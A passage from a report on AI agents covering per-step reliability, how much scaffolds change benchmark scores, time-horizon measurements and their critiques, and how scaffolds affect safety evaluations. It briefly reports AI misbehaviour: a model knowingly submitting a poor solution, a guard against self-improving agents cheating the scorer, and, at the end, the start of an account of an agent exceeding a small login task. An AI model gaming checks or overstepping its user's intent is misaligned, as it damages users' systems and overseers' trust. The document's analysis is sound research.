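The formula also shows how much a benchmark score can understate improvement. If every bug in SWE-bench Verified took 20 steps to fix, a score of 52.8% would correspond to 96.9% reliability per step, and a score of 97% to 99.85%. The error rate per step would fall to about a twentieth while the score not quite doubled.

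Real steps are not independent, however. Yang and colleagues found that when SWE-agent tried to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit the chance of eventual success dropped to 57.2%. A failed edit often means that this part of the job is hard, and the failed attempt also stays in the prompt, where it may mislead the model. So $r$ is not fixed and tends to fall after a failure, when the agent needs it most.

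The formula also underestimates success on long tasks because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 98% reliable on the other half. Its average reliability is 98.95%, for which the formula predicts success on 0.5% of 500-step tasks. The agent would actually complete 30% of them, because it would still finish most of the easier half. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others, which fits differences in difficulty better than a constant risk at every step.

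Some mistakes also produce no error message. The agent that researched the wrong student could have done every later step perfectly and still failed. Software is a favourable case because the agent can see when a program crashes or fails a test. This may help explain why the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng, in *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, still described a bare loop around models such as GPT-5.1 as "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable". Ng wrote that hardly any commercially valuable agents worked that way and that reliable ones needed much more scaffolding, but he expected them to need less as models improved.

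### What changed in training

The models of 2022 and early 2023 were trained mainly on text that people had written, and their first examples of the agent loop came in the prompt. Yao and colleagues had already found that training on the loop helped, using 3,000 of its own successful runs to train smaller versions of PaLM. The loop had been the worst of the four prompting methods they tried on those models, but after this training it was the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter version beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter version.

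Developers have since made such practice a regular part of training, much of it through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The developer puts the model in a sandbox with a task, such as fixing a bug so that hidden tests pass, and lets it try many times. A program checks each result. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. Nobody has to write a correct solution for each task, so the developer can use a very large number of them.

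This kind of training rewards what the early agents lacked. An agent earns nothing if it repeats a failing command until time runs out, but it has a chance of passing if it reads the error message and tries something else. Guo and colleagues describe planning, checking and error recovery as behaviours that scaffolds first supplied and that models are now learning for themselves.

Developers also trained models on fixed formats for tool calls, which reduced malformed requests. That can't explain much of the rise in mini-SWE-agent's scores, because the agent doesn't need the tool-call feature. Its scores depend more on the model's skill with the shell.

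Context windows grew too. Yang and colleagues found that many models of early 2024 had windows too small for their agent, including Llama 3 with 8,000 tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo had 128,000 and Claude 3 Opus 200,000. But GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 18% to 15% when they gave it the full history instead of shortening older outputs. Mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history and works well, which suggests that newer models are also better at finding the relevant parts of a long prompt.

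Nobody outside the leading developers can say how much each change contributed, because the companies were improving their models in other ways at the same time. Practice on checkable tasks probably helps most with similar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out while playing. *Tycho* (2026), a paper from July on agents for these games, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 with the standard scaffold scored 1.52% on the semi-private set, although its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had fixed 82% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with little more than a shell.

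## How much does a better scaffold add to the same model?

Newer models raised mini-SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by 44 points while its scaffold hardly changed. Researchers have also kept the model fixed and replaced the scaffold, with results that look contradictory. Some found no measurable difference between a plain loop and a large commercial scaffold, while others saw the same model's score nearly double.

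The answer affects how far to trust a developer's safety tests, which may understate what a model can do in a better scaffold.

### Gains measured in training compute

An early attempt to size such gains asked how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ scores $p$ on a test, and an added tool or scaffold lifts the score to $p^*$. If a model of the same kind would need training computation $C'$ to reach $p^*$ unaided, then

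$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

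Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 10 for agents. The estimate rests on one agent, LATS, and one test of short programming problems, HumanEval. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem as the model answering directly, so part of the improvement came from extra computation at the time of use. For two other scaffolds, they had too little data to give a figure.

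They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 10 on one test also doesn't mean that a model matches one with ten times the training on everything else. Their point about access has held up better than their estimates. They cited an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, which few organisations could afford, whereas a new scaffold requires no training. They suggested that developers introduce protections somewhat before a model reaches a dangerous level, to leave room for later improvements.

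### Plain loops against commercial scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether its own scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, named after the 2022 paper, is a plain loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals, and only the action with the highest rating is run. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code by running Opus 4.5 in both, and Triframe with Codex by running GPT-5 in both. Anthropic had tuned Claude Code for its own models, and OpenAI had tuned Codex for its own.

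METR measured a time horizon for each combination. To see how much the results depended on chance, it recalculated them on many data sets drawn at random, with repeats, from the original (a bootstrap). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, practically a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Triframe was probably a little ahead, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The commercial scaffolds may have done no better because people normally use them interactively, and METR's tasks have no user. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more "if you want". Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it several times used up most of them with a script that didn't print the results.

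The comparison may have understated what the commercial scaffolds can add. Claude Code's results were still rising when it reached its budget of 8 million tokens, but the horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled the budget. METR also thought that better prompts might have helped both commercial scaffolds moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in that scaffold. It doubted that this version would more than double the horizon, though a smaller increase could still be sizeable.

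*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found small differences. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 terminal tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. With only 50 tasks, even that 8-point gap could be chance.

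Each scaffold had its own pattern of failure, which was much the same with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted plausible but wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two scaffolds with equal scores can therefore need different supervision.

### Gains of twenty points or more

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The benchmark's developers had built a standard scaffold for it, CORE-Agent, so that they could compare models fairly. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. Their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms this and gives results for other models:

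| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

The developers then checked the remaining failures by hand. They found eight correct answers that the scoring program had rejected and one task that had become impossible. Correcting for these brought Opus 4.5's score to 95%.

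They weren't sure what caused the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped older models and hindered newer ones. In either case, someone who tested only with CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was less capable than Opus 4.1.

The choice of tools can matter as much. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on office work, giving them either only a shell or only a catalogue of specific functions. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 174 tasks in a simulated software firm, Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with the catalogue and 69.4% with the shell. GPT-5.5 went from 45.3% to 67.1%. The shell was also cheaper, costing $0.37 per task with Opus 4.8, compared with $1.20 for the catalogue. Adding the catalogue to the shell produced no detectable further gain.

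Part of that gap may reflect the quality of the catalogue. TheAgentCompany doesn't come with one, so Mak and colleagues wrote its 60 functions themselves. On APEX-Agents, a set of 480 banking, consulting and law tasks that comes with its own functions, the shell's advantage was only 5 to 7 points. Mak and colleagues also let the models write short programs that could call only the listed functions. This approach scored below the shell in every case, so a company that restricts an agent to approved functions gives up some of the agent's ability to get more control.

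*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds: a plain loop, one that wrote a plan before acting, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. Starace published the plan for the experiment before running it, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

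Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on the harder questions. However, the plain loop had no text editor and used a different web tool from the two elaborate scaffolds. Those two shared a set of tools and scored almost the same with Opus 4.7, so the tools may explain much of its 28-point gap. That gap also excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's service, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

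### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

The SWE-bench Verified figures in a survey by Guo and colleagues seem to show that a better scaffold raises the same model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% in six scaffolds, a difference of 20 points. Opus 4 and 4.5, which the survey groups together, scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a difference of 4.4 points.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the narrow range mixes two models and the wide range probably does too. The 73.2% score is from Opus 4 and the 77.6% score is from Opus 4.5. The survey dates the 33.6% run to June 2024, before Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October. The other five scores in the wide range lie between 49.0% and 53.6%, a spread about as narrow as that of the Opus scores.

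A fairer test uses the same two scaffolds throughout. The survey has scores for three Claude models in both mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a shell, and the version of SWE-agent that adds editing tools. The editing tools added 10.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 for Sonnet 4 and 5.6 for Opus 4. This supports the view that better models need less help in repairing software, although the runs may have differed in other settings. It doesn't show that scaffolds stop mattering for other kinds of work.

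Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 show no such convergence. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its leaderboard that had been tested in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. The entries come from competing teams that could choose their settings and tune their scaffolds to the test, so some of the gap may not carry over to other tasks.

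Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used the leaderboards to estimate how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from each part. The method treats the chance $P$ that an agent solves task $j$ as the result of four numbers:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu_m + \gamma_s + \delta_{ms} - b_j$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the contribution of the model, $\gamma_s$ that of the scaffold, $\delta_{ms}$ any extra effect of that pair, and $b_j$ the difficulty of the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, models accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 8% and pairs for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, based only on the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. The 14% for scaffolds is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

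Even a share of 8% can make a visible difference. Bulut's figures for Terminal-Bench imply that a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of solving a medium-difficulty task from 50% to about 62%, while a model one standard deviation better raises it to about 82%. The shares also depend on which agents people submit. A leaderboard with both old and new models makes the model look more important than a leaderboard of models released in the same month would.

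The effect of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold is small on average but sometimes obvious. In Bulut's comparison, one company's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

### Twenty times the tokens for the same job

Scaffolds differ far more in cost than in success rate. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave seven scaffolds the same routine job: find a reported problem in an online code repository, apply a supplied fix, submit it for review and count the files in a folder. They checked the repository rather than relying on the agent's report. Across five models, 40 of 46 runs completed the job, and every scaffold succeeded in most of its runs.

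The median successful run used 14,660 input tokens in Pi, the scaffold with four tools, and 288,808 in qwen-code, about 20 times as many. The agents wrote similar amounts of text in all seven scaffolds, but the amount they had to read differed because a scaffold resends its instructions and tool descriptions at every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions came to about 22,000 tokens.

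For a small model running on the researchers' own hardware, the range was even wider. It used 17,416 tokens to finish the job in Tau, another minimal scaffold, and 2.4 million in Codex, 139 times as many. Codex also had 44 extra tools for the repository service in that run, so the scaffold wasn't the only difference. Alier Forment and colleagues ran most combinations only once, on a single job, so the exact ratios could easily change.

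Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose, though their success rates were at most 8 points apart. The token gap is doubtful because it rests on a count of only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn for Goose. A loop that resends the whole conversation at every step should use many times that, so Goose's counter probably missed most of the resent text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token counting as a possible cause. OpenCode and OpenHands, which have more detailed counts, differed by less than a factor of two.

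### Better scaffolds or more attempts?

Different scaffolds often solve different problems, so several together can solve more than the best one alone. This might suggest, but does not prove, that any single scaffold leaves some of the model's ability unused.

However, luck could produce much the same result, because an agent run five times in one scaffold solves more problems at least once than it does in a single run. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this with three recent models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the test. In a scaffold with only a shell, the models solved an average of 67.6% of the tasks in one attempt and 82.0% at least once in five attempts, a gain of 14 points with no change of scaffold.

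Some results are too lopsided to be explained by chance, though. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) presents iCAT-agent, a scaffold in which several agents refine a repair by running the code. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 145 bugs with iCAT-agent that it did not fix with SWE-agent, and the reverse was true of only 10. The added complexity sometimes did harm. For example, iCAT-agent over-engineered the repair of a bug that needed a one-line change, while mini-SWE-agent got it right.

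### Scaffolds that improve themselves

Software can also search for better scaffolds. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a scaffold that had only a shell and let agents revise it for ten rounds, using GPT-5.4 throughout. In each round, one agent attempted all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. Another read the logs and worked out why attempts had failed. A third edited the scaffold's prompts, tools, memory and other parts, and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The system then checked these predictions against the next round's results and reversed edits that had not worked.

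The score rose from 69.7% with the bare shell to 77.0% in about 32 hours. Codex, which people designed, scored 71.9% with the same model, only about two points more than the bare shell. When Lin and colleagues added the new parts to the original scaffold one at a time, the memory alone raised the score to 75.3% and the tools alone to 73.0%, but the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The editing agent was poor at predicting which tasks an edit would break, and only 12% of the tasks it expected to break did. Lin and colleagues barred it from changing the scoring program or swapping the model so that it couldn't raise the score by cheating.

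The finished scaffold also raised the scores of three other companies' models by 5 to 10 points, but on the same 89 tasks used to develop it. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 solved 75.6% of the 500 problems with the scaffold and 75.2% with the bare shell, a difference of two problems. It used 12% fewer tokens with the scaffold.

Wang and colleagues used the method to revise a scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version using 10 others, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revision. Even on the tasks used for the revision, five plain attempts scored 82.0%, compared with 69.7% for five rounds of revision. The 82.0% assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. When the model had to pick its own best attempt, it scored 72.3%, still higher than the 67.4% from a scaffold that the agents had revised without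 test results.

Their version of the method was weaker than the original because it ran for fewer rounds and left out an agent that looked for ideas in other people's scaffolds. Even so, the result gives good reason to suspect that much of the reported improvement came from fitting the scaffold to particular tasks.

The method did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues let the agent rewrite its own scaffold as it played each of the 25 public games. It could keep notes and write tools, such as one that compares successive screens. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. These scores aren't comparable with the 1.52% that Opus 4.8 got on the semi-private games, because the games and conditions differed. The agents also adapted their scaffolds to one game at a time, so the experiment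 doesn't show that those scaffolds would help with new games.

### Why the results differ

The largest gains came from replacing a scaffold that hindered the model. A fixed catalogue of functions may lack one that the task needs, and instructions written for an older model may mislead a newer one. During its comparison, METR found that its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Faults like these can lower a model's measured score by 20 or 30 points. Once the model has a working shell and sensible limits, further work on the scaffold usually adds much less.

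Weaker models generally gain more from a good scaffold. The scaffold that Lin and colleagues' system produced raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 10.1 points, from 51.7% with a bare shell. It added only 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at two reasoning settings other than the one used to develop the scaffold. CORE-Bench is a clear exception, since Opus 4.5 gained more from Claude Code than any of the older models did. Strong models can work around missing conveniences but can't use tools that the scaffold doesn't provide.

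How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. A shell already gives an agent most of what it needs to repair software. A scaffold can add more in a long game, where it helps the agent remember what it has discovered. Answering questions using the web depends heavily on the browsing tool.

A low score in a single scaffold is therefore weak evidence in a safety test that a model lacks an ability. Testers can catch most underestimates with little effort by trying both a plain shell loop and the developer's own scaffold, reading the logs of failed runs and allowing several attempts. For terminal work, a short public script already gives a person most of what a commercial scaffold would provide, so keeping the best scaffolds secret would do little to limit what that person's agent can do.

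## What can current models do in a terminal loop, and where do they fail?

As of late 2026, the strongest public models succeed about half the time on well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. Yet in October, agents at OpenAI finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both figures can be right because they cover different kinds of work, and the time estimates may be based on different people.

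### Tasks of about a working week

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The old suite had too few hard tasks to tell the best models apart. Even after METR enlarged it, as METR (2026) described in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or longer.

The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the leading models' horizons double about every 3.6 months.

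At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$). Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026, could do tasks of about five hours. Ten times that is 50 hours, so the two reported figures are roughly consistent. A 40-hour week is about 600 times GPT-4's horizon of four minutes.

This was faster than even people close to the measurements expected. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied a figure somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. When Cotra (2026) revisited the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon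 at about 12 hours. The November figure is around the top of Cotra's range.

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved nearly everything in the suite except a few very long tasks. Adding longer tasks reduces that problem, but they are slow to time. A professional needs a week for each attempt at a week-long task, and some attempts fail. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates rather than measurements.

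### How solid is the time horizon?

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on the earlier suite, using the results of 26 AI systems, and found that human time predicted AI success well overall. But METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. We therefore can't assume that a one-week horizon on software tasks also applies to other work, such as legal work.

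METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better by all 12 measures they used. The curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so using it mostly changed the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Estimates for current models changed little, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

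Their warning about longer tasks matters more now. Their data stops at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume the same relationship continues beyond that. Another flat stretch might begin at 40 hours, in which case a small improvement could take models from week-long tasks to month-long ones. The curve could equally become steeper, and then a large improvement would hardly move the horizon.

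ErnestScribbler looked at errors in the human times instead. METR averages only the successful attempts. If two people finish a task in six hours and two others give up after ten, METR records six hours, although a typical professional would need longer. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

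METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, who would have finished them faster than an average professional. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short, so METR would be underestimating what the best models can do and perhaps the speed of progress. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

In the other direction, METR thinks its human times are probably too long because its testers were unfamiliar with the tasks. The rapid growth is well established for software tasks, but "about a week" could easily mean a few days or a few weeks.

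### Work that needs judgment

METR also added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's research, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

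The models are also getting better at this kind of work. A year earlier, METR had judged their performance at designing tests "clearly below the bar". It rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", although it still found nothing it wanted to use. Two verbal ratings on a few tasks are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

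METR had seen similar weaknesses in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release (METR, 2026). The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities.

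A poor measure of success may produce no error message, unlike the failed commands that agents got stuck on in 2023. Suppose a researcher asks for a faster program, and the agent measures speed on small files although the users work with large ones. Every test passes and the recorded time falls, but the program may be no faster on the large files. More steps in the loop won't help unless the agent questions its choice of test.

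Training probably explains part of the difference. Developers rely heavily on training models on tasks whose results can be checked. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction is worthwhile, and experts may disagree even then, so this kind of work gives developers far less to train on. Skill from checkable tasks can still carry over to other work, but how much is the main open question about METR's results, and the judgment tasks are too few to answer it.

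### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has data from work that people actually wanted done. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The success rate depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for signs of trouble, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. Such code has to fit into a large existing system and be fast as well as correct, which may be why it is harder.

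OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using despite these failures. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough for more than a thousand fifty-step runs at the $1.76 each cost in the earlier example. A person who hands over several tasks at once can keep only the good results, as long as checking them takes less time than doing the work.

Human help also greatly affects what agents can do. In an earlier post with the same main title, OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a model. A system can help with a task of several days under human direction and still fail more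 than half of the shorter ones when working alone.

### Why a week in one test is two hours in another

One reason for the gap is that METR's software tasks are unusually clean. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer, while real jobs often start with a vague request and depend on other people's decisions. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, agents also did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test. A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test.

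Missing context may be just as important. METR's human times come from newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in METR's own comparison. An OpenAI researcher usually knows the project well. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone who knows the project, and the same ratio applies, a job of two to four hours would take a newcomer 10 to 72 hours. A 46% success rate on such jobs would then be close to the rate expected from METR's figures.

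The comparison is rough because the ratio comes from a small experiment at a different organisation, but it shows how large the effect could be. The researcher may know that a certain test always fails on Mondays, or that a colleague tried the obvious solution last year. The agent starts without that knowledge unless someone has written it down where the agent can find it.

The length of task an agent can handle also depends on the required success rate. METR's best-known figures use 50%, which is too low for someone who wants to delegate a job without checking the result. On METR's tasks, an agent's horizon at 80% is typically about a fifth of its horizon at 50%, so a model that completes week-long tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of about a day.

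A user cannot always get reliable results from an agent with a 50% success rate by running it again. If each run were an independent draw from METR's basic success curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in Nguyen and Fithian's data should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An agent that fails a task once is likely to keep failing it, so repeated attempts help less than one would expect from a 50% success rate.

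### Is the chart misleading?

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is too wide to explain away, and that forecasters have mistaken results on clean tests for ability at real work. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The ratios in the essay imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, though Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

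METR-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have under either the scenario or METR's trend. He doesn't accuse METR of bad faith, and notes that it has been trying to make its tests more realistic.

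Naam estimated the long horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than using METR's direct measurements. For the best model available on 1 September, converting that score into a horizon gives 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes. But METR's own result of about a week at 50% would suggest only about eight hours at 80%, if the usual ratio of five holds. That is 40 times OpenAI's figure, which looks about right as a measure of the disagreement with METR, while 133 overstates it.

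The choice of 80% also makes the gap look wider, especially if some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to find a bug in a part of the program that has none. Suppose that a share $u$ of tasks can't be done by anyone, and that the agent's chance of success on the others follows METR's usual curve. The horizon at a success rate $q$ is then

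$$h_q = h\left(\frac{1-u-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon on the possible tasks and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. For the agent from the first section, with $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 0.86, this gives:

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 5% | 106 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10% | 93 minutes | 11 minutes |
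| 15% | 79 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 66 minutes | none |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. When 15% of tasks are impossible, its 50% horizon falls by a third, but its 80% horizon falls by four fifths. When 20% are impossible, it can't reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

OpenAI's numbers roughly fit this pattern. A curve through 46% success at about three hours and 80% at 12 minutes crosses 50% at a little over two hours, which is about 11 times the 80% horizon instead of the usual five. Under the formula, it would be enough for 12% of the tasks to be impossible to produce this ratio. But missing context or unclear requests could have the same effect, and those do limit what an agent can do for its user.

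Impossible tasks don't explain the slow growth that Naam describes. If their share stays the same, the formula multiplies $h$ by a fixed factor, so the 80% horizon should still double as fast as the agent's skill does. The better reply to Naam is that OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show fast growth. On METR's usual curve, the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October means that the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 in seven months. It therefore doubled about every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. This could overstate progress if researchers learned to hand over more suitable tasks, or understate it if they started to hand over harder ones.

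Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam mentions this objection, but neither side can settle it because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic in November and estimated that progress there might be about twice as fast as before, with AI as a likely cause. Anthropic removed much of the strongest evidence from the published version, which Naam reasonably criticises.

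Naam is right about anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast of when companies can leave a week's research to an agent. OpenAI's data is better evidence on that question. But a dangerous task may be more like METR's tests than like a research job. Someone who wants a program that does one particular thing can often tell at once whether it works. They can also discard nine failures and use the tenth attempt, so they don't need an 80% success rate.

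### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A project by Anthropic shows how far agents can get when the work is long but every part of it is checkable. In September 2026, the company published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down in the 17th century, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, with part of the argument in a joint paper with Richard Taylor.

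Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, so they skip routine steps and rely on results from earlier papers. A proof-checking program can't check a proof with such gaps, so someone has to define every object and write out every step in a formal language, including for each earlier result the proof uses. This is an enormous job for Wiles's proof, which draws on several advanced areas of mathematics.

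Dozens of agents did it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Even two dozen agents working throughout would add up to 264 days of agent time. No one has timed a human attempt at the same job, but the job was clearly much larger than the week-long tasks in METR's suite.

It doesn't follow that a single agent has a horizon of months or years. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could do them at the same time. A formal proof is a little harder to divide, since later parts depend on earlier ones. But once the team has stated an intermediate result precisely, one agent can prove it while another uses it, and neither has to keep the whole proof in its context window.

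The checker also removes most of the danger from small errors, because it rejects faulty steps and the agent can try again before anyone builds on the mistake.

The agents relied heavily on human work. Wiles and other mathematicians had already found the proof, so the agents knew that the goal was reachable and had a route to follow. The researcher in charge had chosen a project with a clear end point. A person also still has to read the final theorem and its definitions to confirm that they express Fermat's claim, because a proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. That is far less work than checking the whole proof by hand.

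## What goes wrong when ordinary users give a model a shell?

Agents have caused serious damage when nobody meant any harm. Typically, the user asks for something small, the agent does more than the user intended, and the extra step is hard to undo. Three well-documented cases happened to the head of an AI safety nonprofit, a director of alignment at Meta, and the founder of a software company, all of whom knew more about the technology than most people who now run agents.

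### A login that became an upgrade

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. On 29 September 2024, he wanted to log in to his desktop computer from his laptop but didn't know the desktop's address on his local network, so he gave the task to an agent he had written. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which excerpts a report by The Register, describes the scaffold as a few hundred lines of Python that let Claude run bash commands on the laptop.

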